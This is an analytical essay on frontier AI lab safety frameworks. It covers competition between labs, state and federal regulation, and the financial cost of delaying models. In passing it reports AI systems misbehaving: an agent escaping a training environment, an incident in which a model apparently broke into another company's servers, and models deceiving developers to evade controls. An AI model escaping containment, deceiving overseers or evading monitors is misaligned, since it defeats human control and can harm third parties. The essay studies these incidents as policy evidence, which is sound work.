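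This disagreement affects the marginal-risk argument. If the Americans are right, Chinese progress depends partly on American progress, so an American company that slows down also slows the labs that copy it, and stopping alone would prevent more risk than it first appears. If distillation is only a minor factor, the Chinese labs would mostly continue as before, and Anthropic's worry about stopping alone is better founded. American companies can't consistently argue both that China owes its progress to copying them and that a slower American frontier would make no difference to China.

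The accusations also make a lead harder to rely on. A company might be six months ahead in research, but its lead may shrink quickly after it releases a model if rivals can learn from the model's outputs. An unreleased model is harder to copy this way, which is one reason for a leading company to delay releasing its next model as well as training it.

### The three scenarios in December 2026

Anthropic probably meets the first half of the condition for being in the lead, given what it said in November about its future models. It fails the second half, because it can hardly claim clear evidence that nobody else will soon have a highly capable model. In September its chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI was starting to help build its successors "across the industry". Google DeepMind's head has since called this a major factor in his lab's gains.

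The evidence that all competitors have strong safety measures is even weaker. Amodei wrote in the same essay that less severe incidents like the one at Hugging Face had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Nobody has published an inside examination of Google comparable to METR's work at Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute gave xAI an F overall in July. Even if xAI won't soon have a highly capable model, which is debatable, the evidence about the others is not strong enough.

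Only the general upleveling scenario could plausibly apply. Liu reports that OpenAI wants its new monitoring to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, and that it adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. If this is significantly better than what Anthropic does, and Anthropic could do the same at a similar cost, Anthropic would have to make a "significant effort" to catch up. Anthropic plans to log and analyse all critical development work, but outsiders don't know enough about either system to say which is better.

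So none of the scenarios currently obliges Anthropic to delay anything, but it is doing so anyway. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. These delays are real sacrifices, and they count against the view that companies do only what their frameworks require. But Anthropic took these steps voluntarily and could reverse them without breaking Appendix A.

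Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as Anthropic's voluntary wait. The difference suggests roughly how much longer the company thinks it could hold back if its rivals had to do the same.

### Does a good example spread?

Anthropic's main answer to the collective action problem is what it calls a race to the top. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that this means showing that responsible practices are possible and letting the market push other companies to copy them, not hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When candidates join Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar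 effect.

There is some evidence that companies adopt each other's safety measures. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy, and some companies now use filters for biological weapons much like Anthropic's. In a February review, Anthropic counted these among the policy's successes. The evidence is weaker for expensive measures. Publishing a framework costs very little, and Anthropic described its current biological safeguards as affordable. A long pause would cost far more, and no company has shown that one would spread. Weaker commitments can also spread, because once one company makes its duty to pause depend on what its rivals do, the others can more easily justify doing the same.

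Amodei admits to a tension in the strategy, since a leading company has more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field by staying ahead. He thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy overall and says the company has at times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. He considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

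Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the bargain is a poor one. He argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so encourages others to do both. This might be worthwhile if the practices at the top were good enough, but he thinks they are still woefully inadequate. He also points out that a company can set an example from second place, as Amodei concedes. He says Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

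Mowshowitz's strongest point seems to be that Anthropic would do less to speed up the field if it could stay slightly behind the leader and still keep most of its influence. Amodei replies that the race to the top is less powerful from second place, but he doesn't say by how much, and the difference would be hard to measure. They also disagree about how safe Anthropic's best practices would be even if everyone adopted them, and they can't resolve that by arguing about incentives.

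### Proposals to hold back together

In the autumn of 2026, both leading companies began to call for joint restraint. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on 11 September that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed at a staff meeting a voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs. In his first essay, published around the same time, Amodei unilaterally committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, but wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments to seek wider agreements with authoritarian states. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably.

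Karpf asks whether the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it down. An agreement among today's leading companies could protect the public as well as the companies themselves, and outsiders would find it difficult to tell which purpose it served. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

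On 30 November OpenAI made a more specific proposal. *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. OpenAI argues that without shared rules, careful labs fall behind. In September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, the company stopped training and testing its strongest models, which it says came "at a real competitive cost".

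OpenAI suggests comparing different companies' models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Lower scores are better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. OpenAI has published its own scores, so other companies can compare theirs.

Perplexity is easy to measure and covers a wide range of text, but it would need careful rules. Companies divide text into different units, so their scores are comparable only after an adjustment. A model also scores better on text it saw in training, so the test text would have to be new or secret. More seriously, companies now improve models substantially through reinforcement learning and better tools. These could make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text, so it could become dangerous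 without reaching the threshold. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other tests. That should reduce this problem.

As Constantin points out, OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies comply, or what would happen to one that didn't. Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a fair description of the proposal so far, since a limit without a number can't stop anyone, but it may be too harsh given that OpenAI presents the post as a starting point for shared standards. In the two-lab example, an agreement of this kind would let both labs stop and reduce the risk by seven points. But each lab would have to trust that the other had stopped, and OpenAI has barely addressed how they would establish that trust.

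OpenAI could make the proposal more convincing without waiting for anyone. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control, and that every frontier lab should be willing to commit to this. But version 2 of the Preparedness Framework still lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival is careless. OpenAI is working on a replacement, which could list the safeguards it would keep whatever its rivals did.

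### Signs that rivals are holding back

The best indicator is how competitors respond when one company slows down, as Anthropic did by postponing a training run. If another leading lab announces a comparable delay by the spring and lets outsiders confirm it, that would be good evidence that one company's restraint can lead others to hold back. If the others use the time to catch up, Anthropic's argument against pausing alone will look stronger. One case won't be conclusive, because companies also change their schedules for reasons unrelated to safety.

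An auditor could also collect every published decision in which a company cites its rivals to justify going ahead. If Anthropic cites OpenAI and OpenAI cites Anthropic, both are relying on a danger that they could reduce together. The auditor could usefully track how many leading developers have had an inside review that could have reached an unfavorable conclusion and whose authors were free to report it. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors can hardly take effect until nearly all of them have had such a review.

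If competitors don't hold back, the most likely failure under OpenAI's framework is a waiver, because the framework already has a clause that allows one. OpenAI would have to announce the adjustment, so outsiders would know about it. Under Anthropic's policy, the duty to delay would never apply, so the company wouldn't need to announce an exception and could truthfully report that it had followed its policy.

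## Will governments do their part?

If rivals won't hold back on their own, governments could make them, since a law can bind every company at once. Safety frameworks need three separate things from governments:

- They act when evidence of danger appears.
- Their rules stay steady enough for a company to plan around.
- Officials don't push companies to weaken safeguards that are already in place.

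A government can manage one of these and fail at another. For example, a government that reacted to every alarming model might change its rules so often that no company could plan for them.

### What the frameworks expect from the state

Anthropic was the most explicit about expecting governments to act. In 2023 it hoped that they would respond once a model crossed a serious threshold. It also hoped that by the time it needed safeguards no single company could provide, "the world would clearly see the dangers" and governments would help put those safeguards in place.

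In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that governments had moved slowly, that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and that discussions of safety had made little progress at the federal level. Anthropic still thinks governments can be persuaded, but that it will take a long time. It no longer expects them to respond just because a model has crossed a threshold.

Companies most clearly need the state's help with security. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five security levels by the attacker that each should stop. The first level stops amateurs, the second professional hackers looking for easy targets, and the third criminal syndicates and insiders. The fourth should withstand routine operations by the leading state hackers, and the fifth their top-priority operations. RAND expects the fifth level to need "assistance from the national security community". Even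 with excellent engineers, a company can't see classified warnings about a planned attack or run counter-intelligence against a foreign spy agency.

In its recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic suggests roughly the fourth level for models that could replace weapons experts or automate research. The exact level depends partly on diplomacy, because developers should defend against the strongest attackers outside a credible safety regime, and members of such a regime would not have to treat each other as threats. A good enough agreement with China could therefore reduce the security an American lab needs.

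Anthropic also wants third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether their arguments are good enough. If national regulators take on this job, it wants countries to harmonise their standards of evidence so that developers don't all move to the most lenient country. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that the federal government should lead the evaluation of the most advanced models because no state has the necessary expertise and access. This only works if a federal agency has enough skilled staff.

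### The rules in December 2026

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for its frontier models and comply with it. The law, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of unreleased weights. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

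The bill was tougher before legislators amended it. According to a California Legislature analysis, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made companies' assessments of internal models confidential. A California State Assembly committee described the approach as "very light-touch" and much narrower than an earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

New York's RAISE Act is similar but allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the law also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, which could matter more than the original text. Legislators softened this law too. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that they cut the maximum fines by 90%, so a company now risks at most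 $1 million the first time it breaks the law and $3 million after that.

The European Union's AI Act (2024) is stricter. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and its developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines, and it can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, under which they write a safety framework and share it with the EU's AI Office.

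| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a framework and comply with it; report incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a framework; report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
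| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable models | In force since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House Accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | None |

For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European penalty would be $600 million. Reaching the same sum in California would take 600 separate violations, and SB 53 doesn't specify whether a month of non-compliance counts as one violation or thirty.

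### When the law enforces whatever the company wrote

SB 53 requires a company to follow its framework but lets the company decide how strict that framework is. Suppose a company promises in its framework to have an outside party test any high-risk model before release. Skipping the test would break the law, unless the company had first deleted the promise from its framework.

Under the statute, a company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It doesn't need anyone's approval, and the law sets no standard for a good justification. The 30 days seem to start when the change is made. If so, a company could weaken its framework on 1 March, release a model on 10 March and explain the change on 31 March. It would still have to publish a summary of its risk assessments by the day of the release. It also could not make materially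 false or misleading statements about its compliance, although reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

Anthropic's own rule is stricter and requires it to publish each new version of its policy by the day that version takes effect. This helps outsiders, but Anthropic could change this rule too.

SB 53 therefore deters secret changes and open breaches, but it may make rewriting promises more attractive, because a company can now be fined for breaking a promise but not for withdrawing it. It also gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises. Anthropic describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public targets and "not hard commitments". There is no sign that SB 53 was the reason, but a company worried about fines might well choose the same wording.

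SB 53 may not even cover the best-known frameworks. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and addresses SB 53 in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. OpenAI also has a companion document for its legal duties. If a court decided that only the compliance document counted, Anthropic could depart from a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy without breaking the law, unless the compliance document contained the same promise.

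The industry as a whole can also lower the standard. SB 53 requires each company to describe how it takes account of "industry-consensus best practices". Four leading developers have already weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally, so it would be hard to argue that such pledges are still the consensus.

European law is less circular, because the AI Act itself imposes the duty to reduce systemic risks. A company that weakened its framework would still have that duty. How much this helps depends on whether the Commission is willing to tell a large company that its framework isn't good enough.

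### Models below the legal threshold

Legislators chose training compute as a threshold because it is easy to define, but it is proving a poor guide to danger. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. Those models would therefore not be frontier models under SB 53.

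The law probably still applies to Anthropic as a company, since one model over the threshold is enough. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures, and another LessWrong user, Vladimir Nesov, replies that "most" leaves room for its strongest models to be larger. But the law requires a framework only for frontier models, so Anthropic could leave its other models out of its framework.

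Anthropic supported the 10^26 threshold as a starting point when California was writing the law. Since June it has recommended 10^25, the figure the EU uses, even though it expects to be affected more than most of its competitors. McCandlish also said that the Hugging Face incident fell outside the rules because they relied on the higher threshold.

A lower threshold might still not have covered that incident. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident generally involves death, injury or a catastrophe (more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage). The term also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and doesn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. If a model broke into another company's servers without hurting anyone, that would probably not qualify unless it had also deceived its developer. The law would cover more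 near misses if it included serious unauthorised access that harmed nobody.

Finding a better measure than compute is difficult. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's record on pretraining loss, the measure behind OpenAI's proposal on perplexity, but acknowledged that loss doesn't reflect what models gain from reinforcement learning. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. It can't make the changes itself, so even a good recommendation may take a year or more to have an effect.

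### Rules that keep moving

The federal government has repeatedly tried to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip from a budget bill a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act days later, as the National Law Review noted. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but Congress can override one, and SB 53 by its own terms gives way to federal law.

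OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, from June 2026, calls for a federal system built on what the states have already agreed on. The main agency would be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to a summary quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models and recommend safeguards, but could not approve or block a release. Under OpenAI's *Public policy agenda*, Congress would override state laws only once a comprehensive federal framework covering the same risks was in place.

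The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, worries that Congress could override state laws before a federal regime is working. The override would take a single vote, but the regime would take years to build, and in the meantime a company could break its own framework without any state or federal penalty. The institute also points out that the blueprint never defines "severe risk", although its rules on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term. CAISI would work out later how to measure the dangers, with help from the companies it is supposed to assess.

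OpenAI does make the override conditional on a federal framework, which partly answers the institute. But Congress could pass a framework well before CAISI had the staff and tests to carry it out. It would be safer to let the state laws lapse only after CAISI had completed its first round of evaluations.

Europe has changed its timetable as well. According to The National Law Review, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the AI Act's duties for many high-risk systems were due to begin. It postponed those duties by 16 months, to December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products such as machinery to August 2028. The delay does not loosen the rules for frontier models, because "high-risk" here covers uses such as screening job applicants, but it shows that the EU will move a deadline at the last minute. A company that had prepared on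 time would have spent money that its slower competitors saved, and may prepare later next time.

Companies have weak grounds for complaining about unstable rules. Anthropic published five versions of its own policy between February and July 2026. Some of the changes tightened the policy, such as the one that let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews. Changes to the law can be improvements too, and lowering California's compute threshold would probably be one. But changing rules make it hard for a company to plan, because it might need two years to build a secure data centre and can't tell which rules will apply when it is finished.

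### Pressure from the Pentagon

In February 2026 the US defence department demanded that Anthropic let the military use its models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared it a supply-chain risk, a label that can also cut a company off from military contractors. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures.

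The dispute is strong evidence that officials may punish a company severely for keeping a restriction they dislike, but weaker evidence about safety frameworks. The two restrictions came from Anthropic's rules on how customers may use its models, not from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the government did not ask it to skip a test for biological weapons or weaken its security. Anthropic refused to give way, so pressure does not always work, though a company that depended more on government contracts might have found refusing much harder.

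The government's side deserves some weight because elected officials, unlike a private company's executives, answer to voters for how the military acts. Someone could agree with the Pentagon about who should decide and still worry about the precedent, because the same threats would work just as well against a safeguard that protects the public from a dangerous model.

SB 53 offers little protection here. It does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activities of the federal government. If such a contract required a company to remove a safeguard promised in its framework, the contract would take precedence over the law. Anthropic's policy provides a modest check by having the Responsible Scaling Officer review major contracts for consistency with the policy. But that officer is an employee,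 and government pressure would probably fall on the chief executive.

This makes labs' need for state help with security more awkward. If a lab can reach RAND's fifth security level only with help from the national security agencies, those agencies can attach conditions. The lab could protect itself somewhat by agreeing the terms before it urgently needs the help, and by publishing which safeguards it will not trade away.

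### Has regulation caught up since the summer?

Anthropic's February 2026 assessment now looks a little too pessimistic. On 29 September, after a summer of incidents, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Duball describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

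The accord had no dates until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has now agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they should have minimum internal standards for these controls, and they "aim" to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. Companies that already have safety teams will find some of this easy. Because the standards are internal, the accord could become circular in the same way as SB 53, with each company measured against rules it wrote itself.

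Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. If it does, the effect will depend mostly on what the accord requires. Requiring companies to meet a common minimum standard would be a real change, but requiring them only to have internal standards would add little for those that already do.

The United States and China have also started talking. Axios reported in September that the two governments had agreed to a dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing incidents. When the presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Voice of America reported that the US treasury secretary described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions, but that no written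 statement released after the talks mentioned it.

An incident channel could be valuable, especially if a model escaped and each side suspected the other of an attack. But it falls far short of the credible regime that would let an American lab lower its guard against Chinese hackers. Verification would also be hard. backslashN argues that Anthropic's low training figures are a problem for proposed treaties that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. A frontier model that needs less computing power than inspectors expect is easier to train undetected.

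Defenders of the frameworks can fairly say that the frameworks influenced the law. Anthropic claims that policies like its own helped to inform SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice. California's legislators give this some support in SB 53, where they describe publishing a framework as an established industry practice and justify requiring one on the grounds that not all developers were reporting consistently. This is an achievement, because companies that would never have published anything voluntarily are forced to publish something.

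But it's a smaller success than Anthropic hoped for in 2023. The American laws mainly require companies to write down and report what they do, whereas Anthropic had expected governments to require strong safeguards once models became dangerous. When the company declared in November that it had met its automated-research threshold, SB 53 didn't require the state to respond. The White House set its deadlines about three weeks later, but these put dates on promises made in September and treated every company alike. The summer's incidents may well have helped produce the accord, which suggests that governments react more readily to visible accidents than to a company's announcement that it has met a threshold.

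### How the commitments would fail

A developer cannot keep a promise to reach the fifth level of security if the government never provides the help this requires. Anthropic avoided this problem by no longer promising safeguards it might not be able to provide alone. A government's inaction can therefore lead a developer to rewrite its framework long before any model crosses the threshold, and an outsider who looked only for broken promises would miss the change.

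Breaches of SB 53 will go unpunished if California's Attorney General is unwilling to act, because only that office can seek the penalty. A citizen or rival who spots a violation has to persuade it to do so. The public may not even know that a violation occurred, since incident reports and assessments of internal models are exempt from public records requests and the state's annual summaries will be anonymous. Some of this secrecy is justified by security, but it makes a year without serious breaches hard to distinguish from a year in which the state ignored them.

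The size of the fine matters too. Suppose a month's delay would cost a company $50 million in lost sales. A $1 million fine would offset only 2% of the gain from breaking the rule, even if the company were certain to be fined. If it thought it had a one-in-five chance of being caught, the expected fine would be $200,000, or 0.4% of the gain. Bad publicity could cost far more than the fine, but a company that didn't mind the publicity would have little reason to wait.

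### What to watch

Enforcement is the clearest indicator of whether governments are doing their part. An auditor could record how many investigations and penalties each authority announces under SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules, and how long each takes. The first case against a large developer would be especially informative, because the company would probably contest what its framework required and whether a later version excused it. A lack of cases means little unless the authority publishes how many reports it has examined.

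Staffing will show earlier whether enforcement is likely. New York's new office and CAISI both need people who can follow a technical argument about a model, and the companies they oversee can pay such people much more. An auditor could compare the number of technical staff in each office with the number of major releases it is supposed to review. An office with eight specialists and forty releases a year will mostly read what the companies send it.

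Testing stability only requires a list of legal deadlines that records which ones governments postpone, by how long and how close to the date. Several deadlines fall within weeks, including the start of the RAISE Act, California's first recommendations on its definitions and the accord's January deadlines. Illinois has also passed a law requiring annual audits from 2028, but if a federal override came first, that requirement would never be tested.

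Pressure on companies is harder to observe, because cases where it succeeds may stay private. Companies could publish how many times governments have asked them to remove or relax a safeguard, and how often they agreed, much as many technology firms already do with government requests for user data. Security rules would sometimes prevent them from giving details, but even a count would help. If a company stopped publishing its annual count, outsiders would know to ask why.

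## Will markets let a company pay for delay?

A promise to hold back a model also rests on the assumption that the company can survive the cost of waiting. A stronger version of this assumption is that customers, recruits, investors and insurers will reward caution enough to cover that cost.

Frameworks strictly need only the weak form. But a company that could survive a cost may still be unwilling to bear it, and leaders would have much less reason to relax their rules if they expected caution to be profitable. Anthropic's "race to the top" also depends on something like the strong form, since rivals will copy an expensive safeguard only if they gain from it.

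### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic went public in November 2026, which required it to publish its finances. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter, up from $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion a year earlier. Quarterly growth was about 47%, down from 144% the quarter before. The company also went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. It attributed the loss mainly to $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice, and to $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations.

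Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that some of the payments run until 2045 and that about a quarter of the total carries conditions or termination rights. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that the total excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments.

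Anthropic has plenty of money for now. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). It then sold 956 million new shares at $83 each, for about $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). The price was above the expected range and valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026).

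Investors also received some warning that principles can cost money. Anthropic explains on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it must balance stockholders' financial interests against its public mission and the interests of the people it affects. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company expects its dispute with the Pentagon over military use could lead other customers to delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts.

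The filing gives investors much less reason to expect a long pause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from it that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will otherwise slow down only if the whole industry does. He thinks the company downplays its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also describes its core business plan as using AI to speed up its own research, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if this fails. If so, a duty to slow automated research would restrict the part of the business that matters most to investors.

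### Why fixed commitments make waiting expensive

Suppose a company has revenue of $10 billion a quarter and spends $8 billion of it on computing, which leaves $2 billion. A delay lowers its revenue by 12%, to $8.8 billion. If the company pays only for the computing it uses, and its use also falls by 12%, the bill drops to about $7 billion and the company has nearly $1.8 billion left, 12% less than before. If it still owes the full $8 billion, it has only $0.8 billion left, 60% less than before.

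Anthropic is closer to the case with fixed costs. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that the company must pay much of its cloud bill even if customers barely use its models, while many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Around 80% of its revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay by usage. In June, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future business, a little over 1% of what Anthropic has now promised to spend. To meet these commitments, the company told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

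Anthropic could reduce this risk by renting more computing power for short periods, since it could let those rentals end during a delay. Short-term capacity costs significantly more, though, and Anthropic plans to replace it with long-term capacity. That is a sensible way to cut costs, but it makes slowing down later more expensive, and no framework requires the company to weigh that.

Fixed costs matter less when a company pauses training than when it delays a release, because it can use the chips it has already paid for to do safety research or serve existing customers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development, compared with $2.4 billion on serving its models to customers. Halting a training run could therefore free a lot of capacity, which would be especially useful if the company would otherwise have to rent more at a premium.

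### What would a month cost?

Growth of 47% a quarter is about 13.7% a month, because 1.137 cubed is about 1.47. If a delay pushes the whole growth path back by one month, revenue at any date is what it would otherwise have been a month earlier. That is about 88% of the original figure (1 ÷ 1.137), a loss of about 12%, or $2 billion in a $17 billion quarter.

| Delay to the growth path | Revenue lost | Loss in a $17 billion quarter |
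|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 6% | $1.0 billion |
| One month | 12% | $2.0 billion |
| Six weeks | 16% | $2.8 billion |
| Three months | 32% | $5.4 billion |

The loss also continues after the delay ends. If growth stayed at 47%, a one-month delay would cost $3 billion in the following quarter and $4.4 billion in the one after that.

These figures are best read as upper estimates, because they assume that all growth depends on new models. Customers also keep using existing models, and some growth comes from businesses finding more uses for them. Rijo reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention is about 900%, meaning customers from a year ago now spend roughly nine times as much. Better models probably explain part of this increase, but the ordinary spread of a new tool through large companies may also contribute. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, estimates that a lead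 on benchmarks loses half its value in six to twelve months, while switching costs last longer. A customer that has built Anthropic's coding tool into its own systems is unlikely to leave over a month's delay.

The actual cost could exceed this estimate, though. The estimate assumes that growth resumes where it left off, but a customer who switches to a rival may never come back. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter partly to a period when its models were weaker relative to others, which suggests that customers notice. But delay costs less as growth slows, as Anthropic expects it to. If growth were 20% a quarter, a month's delay would cost about 6%.

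The same arithmetic gives a rough test of the weak form. If Anthropic's revenue stayed flat for six months instead of growing by 47% each quarter, the company would take in about $28 billion less. That is about an eighth of the roughly $226 billion it would have by combining the money available in September with the proceeds of the share sale. A year without growth would cost about $127 billion, more than half of the total, but this figure is probably much too high because 47% quarterly growth is unlikely to last that long. Anthropic looks able to survive a delay of several months. A much longer one could threaten it if it had already committed to computers for customers who never arrived.

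### What companies have actually paid

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August because its safeguards had fallen behind its models. According to Liu, Sam Altman still expected to release a new model soon and said the pause would affect later releases. Liu also cites reports that OpenAI's revenue grew 18% in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, and that it made an operating loss of $12.3 billion. By the method above, a two-week delay would cost OpenAI at most about $170 million a quarter, a little over 1% of that loss.

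The run that OpenAI kept on hold may have cost more. It was the largest the company had planned, and Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, reported in August that executives had given no estimate of how long the delay would last. OpenAI's wider halt began on September 20 and also covered any use of its strongest models with tools, according to SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), an AI-written summary of a report in The Verge. OpenAI hasn't said how much that halt cost.

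Monitoring is a continuing expense. Liu notes that OpenAI's overhead of about 20% on monitored computing varies a good deal between runs. At 20%, a company that spent $10 billion on computing and monitored a quarter of it would spend an extra $500 million, or 5% of the total. A leading company could afford that, but a finance department looking for savings would easily notice it.

Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so customers may have waited only about a month for an upgrade. Based on OpenAI's second-quarter figures, that delay would cost at most about $360 million a quarter. OpenAI would also lose the money it spent developing the shelved model, unless it reused most of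 the work.

Anthropic has delayed the general release of its Mythos-class models and postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. If the next release also slips by six weeks, the table's upper figure for the cost is $2.8 billion per quarter at third-quarter revenue. The cost of holding back the Mythos-class models is harder to estimate, because a company can still use such a model internally or sell it to selected customers.

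These episodes show that companies sometimes accept real costs for safety. But the delays whose cost can be estimated lasted only two to six weeks, and both companies were leaders with access to a great deal of money. OpenAI was losing nearly twice as much as it earned and growing more slowly than its main rival, yet its investors were evidently still willing to cover the losses. It is unclear whether they would have covered a six-month pause. The sample is also skewed, because outsiders see the delays that companies decided they could afford and rarely hear about the ones they rejected.

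### Do customers and investors reward caution?

Anthropic has the highest grade in the Future of Life Institute's index and has recently grown much faster than OpenAI, which fits the strong form of the assumption. But customers may simply have preferred its models. When Mowshowitz explains the slower third quarter, he mentions that people disliked several versions of Claude Opus and that Astra was impressive. OpenAI had placed Astra at the Critical level for cyberattacks, but this doesn't seem to have deterred many buyers. They may have trusted the added protections or not thought about the rating.

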